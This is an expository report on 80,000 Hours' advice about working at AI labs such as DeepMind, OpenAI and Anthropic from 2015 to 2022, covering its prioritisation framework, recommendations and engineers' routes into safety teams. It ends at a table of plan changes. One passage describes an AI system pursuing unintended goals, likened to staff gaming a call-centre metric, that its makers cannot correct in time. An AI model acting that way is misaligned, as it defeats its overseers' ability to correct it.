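# 80,000 Hours and effective-altruist career advice on jobs at AI labs, 2015–2022

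## What is 80,000 Hours, and how does it advise on careers?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit in London that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The name refers to the hours in a working life: 40 a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. From the mid-2010s the organisation encouraged some readers to take jobs at AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, especially DeepMind, OpenAI and later Anthropic. It gave this advice because it feared what those systems might become. It was therefore encouraging people to work for the companies whose products worried it, and people inside and outside the organisation have argued about the advice ever since.

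80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a social and philosophical movement that developed partly in Oxford around 2010. Its adherents try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how a given amount of money or time can help others most. They aim to be impartial, counting a stranger abroad as much as a neighbour. Many extend this to people not yet born and treat the far future as a moral priority, a view known as longtermism.

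In early 2011 Benjamin Todd, an Oxford student of physics and philosophy, and William MacAskill, a philosopher there, gave a lecture on how to choose a career that led to the founding of 80,000 Hours. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), Todd recalls that just over twenty people attended and about six of them went on to make big changes to their careers. Some listeners suggested starting an organisation. EA Forum's *80,000 Hours*, an encyclopaedia entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, dates the founding to July 2011 and gives the first name as High Impact Careers. A full-time team followed in 2012. Todd turned down a job offer in finance at the time because he reasoned that moving even one person a year into a high-impact career would do more good than any job of his own.

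In its early years, the group strongly emphasized earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. From around 2015, it shifted towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. Its advice on AI labs came after that shift.

80,000 Hours writes its advice, including its advice on AI labs, for people who have a choice of careers and are in a position to make helping others a main goal, rather than for school leavers in general. It now describes its core audience as people aged 18 to 45 in English-speaking countries. An earlier, narrower plan put at least half of the group's effort into English speakers aged 20 to 35 with perhaps a 5% or better chance of entering a priority path, the group's term for the careers it most recommends.

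80,000 Hours publishes problem profiles, which rate how pressing a world problem is and explain how to work on it, and career reviews, which each assess one career path. Its podcast, which started in 2017, consists of long interviews with people who work on the problems. Its advisers also talk to readers one to one (over 7,500 people by early 2026), and its job board lists vacancies under rules that were later disputed. All of this is free. By their own account, more than 3,000 people have moved to a higher-impact path because of the organisation. Its biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also gave money to OpenAI.

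### Choosing a problem

In Todd's outline, a reader first asks which global problems are most pressing, then what holds back progress on them and which careers might remove that obstacle, and finally which of those careers suits them. 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability, three criteria it adopted from Open Philanthropy.

A problem's scale is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*, a chapter of its career guide, illustrates this with phone chargers. In 2005 the BBC urged Britons to unplug theirs to save power. David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, worked out that if everyone did so, Britain would save at most 0.01% of its personal power use. Home insulation could save over 750 times as much.

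Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to the problem. The first people to work on a problem tend to take the easiest opportunities, leaving harder ones for those who come later. Solvability is how much progress extra effort would bring. The guide's example is Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders into prisons to deter them from crime. The programme was popular, but it probably made them commit more crimes than similar young people who never went.

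Behind the plain version stands a formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the quantity that matters, the good that one more worker or dollar would do, and breaks it into three parts. Written out, they are:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person)

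These are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms. Because problems differ widely, 80,000 Hours scores each part on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, and adds the scores. A problem that attracts $10 million a year scores 8 for neglectedness, and one that attracts $1 billion scores 4. If the two are equal in scale and solvability, an extra person does a hundred times as much good working on the $10 million problem.

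Until February 2017, 80,000 Hours rated solvability qualitatively. It then began asking what percentage of the problem doubling the resources would solve, a change set out in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*. It counts gambles at their expected value, so a 10% chance of solving everything scores the same as a certain 10% reduction. This allows long shots, such as research on the safety of AI systems that do not yet exist, to compete with more certain work.

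The scale score involves the most contestable judgement. 80,000 Hours gives a 1% reduction in the risk of human extinction the same score as an end to extreme poverty. Anyone who accepts this equivalence will find extinction risks near the top of the list, unless those risks already get a great deal of attention or are almost impossible to reduce. People who reject it may end up with a very different list. 80,000 Hours concedes that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain and depend on one's values. It is reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another when their scores differ by four points or more, and it considers a gap of three or fewer a close call. Four points nominally represents a hundredfold difference, so the method can distinguish only between problems that are very far apart.

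### Choosing a job

The next step is to compare jobs that address the chosen problem. 80,000 Hours' *Reasoning behind our framework* dates the first version of its career framework to July 2013. That version had two factors, role impact and career capital. The group added personal fit later, when it extended the framework from careers in the abstract to individual people's decisions. The group's *What should you look for in a job?* also lists supportive conditions, such as tolerable hours and good colleagues, because people who dislike their work burn out.

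Role impact is the good a job lets someone do now, through the work itself, donations from the salary, or the chance to speak up for a cause. A nurse who gives a tenth of her pay to charity has impact through both her work and her donations.

Career capital is the skills, connections, credentials and savings that raise a person's later impact. A cook who spends two years in a good restaurant kitchen leaves with technique, contacts, a good name on her CV and perhaps some savings, all of which help if she wants to open her own restaurant. 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs put you in the best long-term position?*, a guide chapter revised in 2023, also includes character, because people pick up their colleagues' habits. On this view, people early in their careers should weigh career capital more heavily than immediate impact because they have decades in which to use it.

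Readers often took this to mean that they should join a prestigious consultancy first, which Todd called a misunderstanding. He described someone choosing between consulting and a career as a magician, with a realistic chance of getting a major television show in India. Todd thought magic might well build more career capital, because the achievement would stand out more and the person would learn about media and gain an audience in an important country. He also doubted that someone who could go straight into AI policy at a good think tank should take a well-regarded corporate job first.

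Personal fit is how well a given person is likely to do in a given job. If two graduates take the same maths teaching job and one teaches twice as well, 80,000 Hours counts her impact as twice as large. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* says that fit is often the most important factor once someone has found a few promising paths, partly because a few people account for much of the success in many fields. The problem framework adds up to four points for fit, and 80,000 Hours wants a gap of four points before it prefers one problem to another with any confidence. A less pressing problem can therefore be the better choice for someone who fits it well.

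To estimate their fit for a field, readers start with how often people succeed in it, adjust for their own record, and then run small tests. Todd mentioned an academic who had thought at length about spending a year's sabbatical in another place without considering a week's visit. After the tests, 80,000 Hours usually advises readers to take the option that would have the highest impact if things go well, keep a backup plan, and review the decision about once a year. Todd warned that the group's published rankings were only a way to generate ideas, and that readers relied on them too much.

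### Replaceability

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if you declined the job. Suppose a surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired another surgeon, who would have saved many of the same patients. Her true contribution is the additional lives saved because she took the job.

The surgeon appears in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post in which the organisation retreated from its early use of the replaceability argument. The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. Even at half its apparent size, a large benefit or a serious harm would still be substantial. The real figure is hard to find because an employer may fail to hire anyone else at the same salary, or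 the best candidate may be much better than the runner-up. The runner-up may also do something useful elsewhere, which sets off further effects that nobody can trace.

The post raises a further objection about harmful jobs. Most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming someone even if the harm would happen anyway. For example, it is still wrong to shoot a man just before a hitman does. Taking a harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation, and encourage others to do the same.

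80,000 Hours admitted that it had at times presented a "misleadingly simple view" and had used it in partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. It apologised, mainly because it feared that the argument had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations. Under the corrected view, someone offered a job at an AI lab cannot assume that an equally good person would do it if they declined, whether the job is to work on safety or to make the systems more powerful.

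### Why it worried about AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In April of that year, its *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* announced a new problem profile on AI. It reported that many experts saw a significant chance that people would build machines with abilities beyond their own within the century. This could go extremely well or end in catastrophe through accident or misuse.

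80,000 Hours worried most about accidents in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, for example, some will hang up on customers, which the rule rewards but the manager did not want. The manager can notice and change the rule, but the makers of a system much more intelligent than themselves might not notice the problem in time, or might be unable to correct it. The group thought the main opportunity was research in computer science, mathematics and philosophy to keep such a system's actions and goals in line with human intentions. It estimated that total funding for research on these risks was well under $10 million a year, which made the field look neglected as well as important.

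### The three labs, and two kinds of work

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind had safety researchers by 2016. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft became a major investor. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and led its early safety work. He left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic is a private company owned by its founders, staff and outside investors, and it has had safety researchers from the start.

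All three labs have employed people to do both safety work and capabilities work, which can conflict. Safety work aims to reduce the risks of AI systems, for instance by finding out why a model misbehaves. Capabilities work makes AI systems better at tasks, whatever its effect on safety. In the podcast's first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) discussed this conflict with Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage worried that a developer afraid of losing its lead to competitors could add hardware and data to make a system more capable before anyone understood how it would behave, and would be tempted to skip safety measures that reduced performance. Safety measures that required few resources and little loss of performance would ease the problem, because labs would give up less by adopting them.

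In this report, a safety role is a job whose main purpose is to reduce the risks of AI systems, through research or engineering. Every other job at a lab is a non-safety role, including both press officers and engineers who make the next model more capable. In practice, jobs do not divide this neatly.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as safety work. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. OpenAI later used the approach to make its language models follow instructions. This made the models easier to steer, as the research intended, but also much more useful to paying customers. Some people count that as progress on safety, while others count it as capabilities work because it made the technology more commercially attractive and so gave companies more reason to hurry.

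## Which jobs at AI labs did it recommend, and how highly?

From 2018, AI policy and safety research topped 80,000 Hours' list of careers, and people could do both at a lab. The group's view of the labs themselves was less consistent. In 2017 it called DeepMind and OpenAI good places to work, without limiting this to particular jobs. In a career review dated November 2021, it was confident about only a handful of teams at each.

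A recommendation could be a ranking of career paths, a named employer or a listed vacancy. A career-path ranking rates a kind of work, such as safety research, wherever people do it. Naming an employer recommends an organisation, though most of its staff may do other kinds of work. A listing points readers to one post, and how strongly it recommends that post depends on the list's rules. A reader who saw safety research at the top of one page, DeepMind on another and a DeepMind engineering vacancy on the job board could easily combine them into advice that 80,000 Hours had never given.

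### The first reviews, 2015 and 2016

In 2015 the field had few employers of any kind. That August the American charity evaluator GiveWell reported in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that only a few small institutes were working in it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, to pass on to researchers.

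In December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, 80,000 Hours published a career review, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines*. Its staff spoke to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies for the review. They told readers that they could work in industry, academia or nonprofits, without ranking these options. They considered a PhD a natural next step, though some people could skip it. For technical work, readers needed to be able to do well in a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics. Economists, philosophers and historians could contribute to forecasting and strategy.

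In the review, 80,000 Hours also warned that choosing the subject was a professional risk for young researchers, because academics did not yet respect it much. It said that anyone who later left would have good fallback options, especially in the technology industry. It did not assess whether the problem deserved the effort, and referred readers to GiveWell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others for that. Its advice was for people who already wanted to work on AI risk.

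When announcing its first AI problem profile in April 2016, 80,000 Hours called research the main opportunity but named no employer. A reader could have followed that advice in a university department instead of a lab.

### The 2017 profile

Robert Wiblin, the group's research director, was far more specific the following year. His profile *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin, 2017), which the website American Security Today also carried, placed AI in the first tier of problems, "among the most pressing problems to work on", and gave it three scores.

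- **Scale: 15 out of 16.** The group put the risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%.
- **Neglectedness: 8 out of 12.** About $10 million a year went to the problem.
- **Solvability: 4 out of 8.** The group thought that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%.

The solvability score meant that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by 1% of its existing level, for example from 10% to 9.9%, or from 1% to 0.99%. The scales are logarithmic, so the score does not mean that the problem was half solvable.

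Even a reduction that small could justify a career. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on the problem, so doubling the effort might have meant adding roughly another hundred. If they shared the credit equally, each would have reduced the risk by between one in a million and one in 100,000. Judged by expected value, as 80,000 Hours judges gambles, that is a great deal for one person to achieve if the catastrophe could kill billions.

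The figures in this calculation were uncertain. The risk estimate spanned a factor of ten, and the 1% was a judgement that nobody could test. Wiblin classed the profile as "medium-depth", which meant interviews with at least five people and a close look at one or more key uncertainties. The interviewees he named all already worked on the problem or funded others who did. They included Bostrom and the head of MIRI, as well as the donor Jaan Tallinn and the DeepMind researcher Jan Leike. For the timing of advanced AI, he cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, of whom 29 replied. More than half of the 29 thought there was a better than even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050.

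Wiblin linked to sceptics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who expected change to be too gradual and too widely spread for any one actor to gain great power. Wiblin replied that nobody needs to be certain of a fire before buying insurance. That is a fair argument for doing some work on the problem, but it is weaker support for a precise score or for advising the next person to work at one place rather than another.

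He then listed five ways to help, several of which involved labs. The first was technical research. Few people could do it, and the field needed researchers more than money, so for someone suited to it this could be "one of the highest-impact things you can do with your life". He wrote that these researchers mostly worked in universities and at companies such as DeepMind or OpenAI. The second was policy research and practice, where he again named the labs.

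Wiblin's third suggestion was the supporting work that research organisations depend on, such as personnel, accounting, project management and communications. About half of their staff do this work, and he thought people underrated it. His example was a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute who had helped it grow from 5 staff to 16. The fourth was advocacy, which included rising through the ranks of an organisation such as Google or the US military and promoting concern for safety there. He warned that someone in that position could probably give only a fraction of their time to advocacy. The last was earning to give, mainly to fund groups such as MIRI that could not get academic grants.

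Wiblin already mentioned some non-safety roles in 2017. He also told people preparing for policy careers that they could build career capital at a company developing AI, "e.g. Google". But he mentioned these options only briefly in a long list, and he emphasized technical research far more.

Near the end, Wiblin listed what he called the ten most significant organisations, "all of which would be good places to work". DeepMind came first, in an entry that also mentioned Google Brain, another of Google's research groups. The Future of Humanity Institute was second and OpenAI third. Wiblin did not describe the order as a ranking, and a significant organisation is not necessarily the best one to join. He wrote that DeepMind was probably the largest and most advanced group developing general machine intelligence, and that some of its staff worked specifically on safety and ethics.

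Since the profile was about reducing risk, he probably meant jobs that did that. But he did not write this down, and his links led to the organisations' general vacancies pages, so the DeepMind link showed whatever DeepMind was hiring for. 80,000 Hours also kept a longer list, with links to vacancies, of every organisation it knew to be working on AI safety, and being listed there meant only that 80,000 Hours had heard of the organisation.

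### Policy jobs

Wiblin listed six options for policy research with a long-term focus and called them all "great places to work". One was DeepMind and OpenAI, listed together, and the others were the Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe's group at Yale, the Alan Turing Institute and two centres at Cambridge. He also said that people might one day put AI policy into practice from senior roles at technology companies, or from jobs in the White House, the defence establishment or the European Commission.

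In 2017, 80,000 Hours published a separate guide to AI policy careers by Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, who suggested DeepMind and OpenAI as places to work. When Wiblin interviewed him that June and asked what someone would do there, Brundage said they would think about what the problems were and try to solve them, which was fairly similar to his own work at Oxford. He said a policy researcher at a lab had the advantage of seeing which problems came up as the technology developed. He also thought well of the labs' conduct so far, because researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind had been early to call for safety work and to publish it.

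Wiblin asked Brundage whether there was any vacancy he wished someone would fill. Brundage named a policy research post at DeepMind and told suitable listeners that they "should definitely apply". This was a very direct recommendation, but it covered only one policy job and came from a podcast guest who was not ranking careers for 80,000 Hours.

Brundage also called academia a great place for the work, and resisted the suggestion that people in government would be irrelevant because they were far from the latest systems. Someone in a congressional office would learn what was politically practical, much as they would learn what was technically practical in a lab. For people with technical training, he recommended fellowships that place scientists in Congress and federal agencies. Lab policy jobs were "pretty competitive", and he advised readers who could not get one to look widely and work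 in a neighbouring area until the field grew.

### Priority paths, 2018 to 2020

In August 2018, 80,000 Hours brought its career rankings together in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018). It summarised them for the effective altruism community that September in *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018). Of ten priority paths, it ranked AI policy and strategy first and technical research on AI safety second, ahead of grantmaking, work at effective altruist organisations, biosecurity and quantitative trading to fund donations.

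80,000 Hours did not explain the numbering in that summary, so the gap between first and second place may mean little. It called all ten paths "extremely competitive" and suggested that people test them if they had some chance of being a good fit. For everyone else, it listed five broader categories, such as government work and jobs at effective nonprofits, and expected almost any graduate to find at least one good option among them. So the two AI paths were top recommendations for only a small minority of readers.

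Neither path was specific to labs, since a civil servant or a university researcher could also follow one. The list had no path for lab staff outside safety and policy. It included operations management, but at organisations focused on global catastrophic risks and effective altruism, a description that fits a company like DeepMind poorly.

In 2019 the group gathered its advice into a "key ideas" page of more than 20,000 words, which became the most-read page on its site. In an interview with Wiblin and colleagues about that page, Benjamin Todd warned against relying on the group's rankings.

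In August 2020, Koehler (2020), in *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, included a separate entry for "non-technical roles in leading AI labs", alongside other possibilities such as research management, working as a personal assistant and studying the history of large social trends. According to the forum version, *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours’ priority paths*, the group compiled the list by asking six advisers which paths more people in effective altruism should explore, and which ones others, including 80,000 Hours, undervalued.

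80,000 Hours had a weaker basis for recommending these new ideas than for its priority paths, and it said so. It thought some of them would usually do less good than a priority path for someone who could succeed equally at either. It could not recommend others widely because they were risky or had room for only a few people. A 2025 version of its website still made this distinction, listing safety research and long-term AI policy under "Top-recommended careers" and non-technical roles at leading labs under "Sometimes-recommended careers".

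### The career review of safety research

The clearest statement about particular jobs is in *AI Safety researcher career review* (Todd, 2021). It rated the career "Recommended", meaning that for a reader well suited to it, the career "may be the best way for you to have a social impact". The career was also a priority path, so 80,000 Hours was especially keen to advise people on it one to one.

Todd described the aim as a job at one of the top safety research centres, in industry, a nonprofit or a university, and then working towards leading research. He divided the jobs into research, which sets the direction, and engineering, which builds the systems and runs the analysis. The usual first step for researchers was a PhD in machine learning at a good university, but engineers could do without one. He thought that academic centres and DeepMind, which together had a large share of the best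 positions, would probably require a PhD for research jobs. A PhD also left other careers open, such as AI policy, applied AI and earning to give.

To test fit, he asked whether the reader had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning, though this was not a requirement. In 2015 and 2017 the group had asked about the top 20. The questions were not identical, but the change suggests that the group had come to see the best jobs as harder to get.

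His own examples did not fit the advice about doctorates very well. Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler had each left a PhD programme before going to OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who started at Google Brain, had no degree. In August 2023 a reader, Tyler Johnston, suggested that the advice was out of date. He quoted Leike, who had said on the group's podcast that someone starting a PhD now might not have enough time.

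Todd reported that 80,000 Hours had advised over 100 people on this path and that "several" already worked at the centres he had mentioned, which included DeepMind, OpenAI and university institutes. He did not say how many people took the advice. "Several" is not necessarily a poor result, since a PhD takes years and some of these people may still have been studying.

Todd was much more cautious about employers than Wiblin had been. At DeepMind, 80,000 Hours was "only confident" about roles in safety, ethics, policy and security, and at OpenAI it was confident only about the policy, safety and security teams. Elsewhere in the same review, Todd wrote that it could be useful for people who understood the risks to join AI research teams that did not focus on safety. The two passages are compatible, because joining such a team can be useful for some people without being a safe recommendation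 for readers in general, but each passage read alone would give quite a different impression of the advice.

The limits on DeepMind and OpenAI jobs were probably added between November 2021 and June 2023, but it is hard to say exactly when. The review is dated 23 November 2021, and its list of employers includes Anthropic, so the list cannot be older than that year. Todd also points readers to a guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith that came out in 2022, so somebody must have edited the text after its stated date. 80,000 Hours published a new career review of safety research in June 2023. In August 2022, it had released a longer problem profile, Hilton and 80,000 Hours' *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022).

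| Date | Document | Lab jobs named | Strength of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Career review, 80,000 Hours | Research in "industry"; no lab named | One of several routes, for people already interested |
| April 2016 | Announcement of problem profile, 80,000 Hours | None | Research is the "main opportunity" |
| 2017 | Problem profile, Wiblin | Technical and policy research at DeepMind and OpenAI | First-tier problem; both labs "good places to work" |
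| June 2017 | Brundage interview, Wiblin | Policy research at DeepMind and OpenAI; one DeepMind vacancy | Strong, but a guest's opinion |
| August 2018 | Priority paths, 80,000 Hours | AI policy and safety research, at labs or elsewhere | First and second of ten paths |
| August 2020 | Further career ideas, Koehler | Non-technical roles at leading labs | Promising, but outside the priority paths |
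| November 2021, edited later | Career review, Todd | Safety, policy and security at DeepMind and OpenAI, plus ethics at DeepMind; Anthropic without limits | "Recommended", and a priority path |

### Labs compared with universities and nonprofits

AI labs were always a minority of the employers that 80,000 Hours named. About half of the ten organisations Wiblin named in 2017 were university centres, and most of the others were small nonprofits. DeepMind and OpenAI differed from the rest mainly in being larger and better funded. The new Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley expected to spend several million dollars a year, while OpenAI had $1 billion in pledges.

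Wiblin wrote that OpenAI's founders had set it up to research how to make AI safe and to share the results freely. Yet he put worldwide spending on safe AI in 2017 at only $9 million. OpenAI's pledged funding was not a yearly budget, but the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI was expected to spend most of its money on something other than safety. His short description gave readers little sign that most jobs there might be in capabilities work.

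Todd's later list also had ten organisations, but it was alphabetical, so the order did not show preference. Three were labs, two were university centres and five were nonprofits. He did not limit which jobs he recommended at the university centres or nonprofits. Such a limit would have excluded little work at MIRI or at Redwood Research, a nonprofit doing applied safety research.

He attached none to Anthropic either. He called it "an AI safety and research company" and listed among its interests code generation and scaling laws (the study of how AI systems improve with more data and computing power), both of which can make systems more capable. A reader of Todd's list could count a job training Anthropic's models as recommended, while the same job at OpenAI fell outside the teams in which 80,000 Hours had confidence.

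## How did engineers enter lab safety teams without a doctorate, and how many people followed?

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours began telling software engineers that they might be able to join a safety team at an AI lab after only a few months of study, without a doctorate. Its main example, Daniel Ziegler, had prepared for about six weeks. The number of people who followed him is much harder to establish, because 80,000 Hours counted career changes of every kind together and relied heavily on people's own accounts of what had caused them.

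### The route through graduate school

Until then, the usual route ran through a PhD in machine learning. In 2017, 80,000 Hours published a career review on how to enter such a programme and test one's fit for it. The group also made technical safety its largest focus that year. Its *Annual review December 2017* describes the typical recruit as someone in their early to mid-twenties who had studied a quantitative subject and knew of effective altruism but was not active in it. They read the group's articles on AI safety, found the next steps more concrete than anything they had read elsewhere, and applied for advice. An adviser then discussed their fit for the work, gave them further reading and introduced them to people in the field. More than half of the people the group counted as moving into technical safety had a similar story.

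By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours claimed credit for influencing more than 15 graduate students who were aiming to do technical safety research. One had published a safety paper and three more were working on one. 80,000 Hours estimated that only 40% of the people who made larger career changes that year had started to have an impact, compared with 72% the year before, because so many were still studying.

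The group also worried that it might be pushing people towards overly competitive jobs, such as those in AI safety research, and that some would burn out or become disillusioned. It thought a master's degree in machine learning was a fairly safe way to test the path, because someone who later gave up on safety would still be in a good position.

### Two people who left their PhDs

The podcast episode *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presented a quicker route. In it, Wiblin interviewed Ziegler and Catherine Olsson, who had both left doctoral programmes. He said 80,000 Hours had already covered how to finish a PhD and then join a lab, but that people were much less clear about how to get a useful research job without a PhD.

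Ziegler studied computer science at MIT, and his undergraduate research involved proving that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a PhD in machine learning although he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do and no research idea that he thought would make much difference. An online analysis of his genetic data had also wrongly indicated that he had a rare heart condition.

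After a couple of months off, he decided to apply for engineering jobs at OpenAI and MIRI. He said an engineer could rely more on other people's thinking. He had to judge which group had the most promising approach to safety, but did not have to invent one himself.

Olsson, who had also been at MIT, spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and asked if he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project for her afternoons and evenings, and later hired her as a software engineer.

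Olsson's work at OpenAI was outside safety. She helped build Universe, a project meant to turn almost any computer game into a training environment for AI systems, and then a way to measure how well OpenAI's systems played the game Dota 2. By the time of the interview, she had moved to Google Brain, where her team studied how tiny changes to an image can make a system mislabel it. Ziegler had gone straight into a lab's safety team, while Olsson had taken an engineering job first and moved closer to safety research later.

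OpenAI's safety team was training systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better, and it wanted engineers to build the websites that collected those judgements and to make the experiments run faster. The team had about six members and had just advertised for a software engineer with no experience of machine learning. Ziegler estimated that perhaps 75% of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's: building models, running experiments and fixing bugs. Researchers also had to keep up with the literature and come up with new directions.

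Olsson limited her advice to certain kinds of research and to the situation in 2018. She said engineers could already work on some safety questions, but others needed experienced researchers because nobody yet knew how to approach them. She also objected to treating AI safety as one field. MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, had little in common with OpenAI's experiments, and preparing for one would not make someone ready for the other.

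### Six weeks of preparation

Ziegler first asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks full-time on deep reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, such as points in a game. Deep reinforcement learning, which OpenAI relied on heavily, uses neural networks to do this.

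The two worked from a list of about 50 key papers that Josh Achiam, a researcher on the same safety team, had compiled. They read 20 to 30 of them, each spending about an hour and a half alone with a paper before they discussed it for half an hour. That comes to 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of six ordinary working weeks. They spent much of the remaining time writing code.

Ziegler and his housemate rebuilt a handful of the algorithms in the papers, spending 2 to 10 days on each and often running several experiments at once. Some of these algorithms learn to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Others adjust the program's behaviour directly, making rewarded actions more likely. They tried each algorithm on an easy task before moving to harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. They had to choose the easy tasks with some care, because even balancing a pole on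 a moving cart requires a program to account for effects many steps ahead, which some algorithms do badly.

Once an algorithm partly worked, they looked for the remaining bugs instead of only adjusting its settings. They reread the code and tracked measures such as policy entropy (how random the program's choices are). If entropy falls too soon, the program has probably stopped trying new actions. They kept working on one algorithm until their version performed nearly as well as the one OpenAI had published, which required studying small details of OpenAI's code, such as how it prepared the data.

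By the end, Ziegler could turn the mathematics in a paper into a working program, and he thought this skill got him through the interview. OpenAI hired him, and MIRI also offered him a job. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the underlying concepts and mathematics.

Wiblin and Harris contrasted Ziegler's six weeks with the six years the PhD might have taken. The comparison makes the quicker route look better than it was. Ziegler had hoped to do useful safety research during the doctorate, so those years would not all have been preparation. A PhD also teaches people to choose their own research questions, a skill OpenAI did not need from him. He already had a computer science degree from MIT and a place at Stanford, so the six weeks came on top of years of training. The comparison is fairer for someone who already programs very well and is happy to build other people's ideas.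 For that person, several more years of study could be a poor use of time.

80,000 Hours also chose its two guests because they had succeeded, so an engineer who studied for six weeks and then failed the interview would not have appeared on the podcast. The two cases show that the route existed, but calculating its success rate would require knowing how many people tried it.

### Olsson's guide and its fallback

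Olsson wrote *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a step-by-step 80,000 Hours guide to accompany the episode. It was for people with a technical degree or similar experience who could pass a software engineering interview at Google. They usually had to be willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. She thought some of them could apply immediately, because certain safety teams did not require machine learning experience.

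The others should take an introductory course and then practise building and debugging established algorithms. Judging by people who had already done this, she expected it to take at least 200 hours of focused work, which is five weeks at 40 hours a week, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week alongside a job. Ziegler's six weeks would come to 240 hours at 40 hours a week, but he sometimes coded for 12 hours a day, so he probably did much more than the minimum.

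Olsson also suggested that readers write to the team they hoped to join before they began preparing, as Ziegler had done, so that its manager could point out anything they could skip. Learners did not have to produce original research or focus on safety at this stage, so the preparation would have served just as well for a job in capabilities work. Whether they used their new skills for safety or capabilities depended on the employer and team they chose.

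The guide listed jobs that were open at the time. OpenAI's safety team, MIRI and the research organisation Ought had openings that did not require machine learning experience. OpenAI's safety team also had openings that required it, as did DeepMind, Google AI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

For readers who could not get a safety job, Olsson suggested taking "a role in which you can gain relevant experience" and moving to safety later. But she warned that research engineering jobs outside safety were likely to be more competitive than those on safety teams, so this second choice might be even harder to get. She also mentioned one-year residencies at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft. She gave no evidence on how many people who took the indirect route later moved to safety.

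Ryan Carey, a safety researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, was similarly encouraging in 2019. He thought someone with a couple of years as a Google engineer and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top industry lab, and that people from less prestigious companies had a fair chance at a top academic lab. If neither worked out, he said, there were plenty of ordinary machine learning jobs. He told people not to leave their current job unless they could easily find another. Ziegler agreed, and added that besides reproducing one paper in full, people should roughly rebuild the algorithms from several papers.

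Demand for engineers seems to have grown after that. In November 2021 Andy Jones published a call for more engineers in AI safety, and 80,000 Hours linked to it when it updated Olsson's guide in February 2022. In the update, 80,000 Hours wrote that the need for software engineers seemed "even greater today" than in 2018, and that newcomers did not have to know as much about AI safety as the guide implied. The lower knowledge requirement made entry easier, but it also meant that new engineers would depend more on colleagues to judge whether a project reduced risk.

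### How the group counted career changes

80,000 Hours measured its success mainly by what it called plan changes. In 2017 it counted one when a person reported switching career plans because of the group and expected to do more good as a result. It rated each change by how much additional good it expected its own contribution to produce. A small step, such as changing graduate programme, might rate 1, and entering a priority path usually rated 10. By the end of 2017 it had added ratings of 100 and 1,000 for the most valuable changes.

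80,000 Hours (2019) gave these totals in its review of 2018, for all causes together:

| Year | Rated 1 | Rated 10 | Rated 100 | Rated 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 144 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 2016 | 653 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 632 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2018 | 487 | 38 | 10 | 0 |

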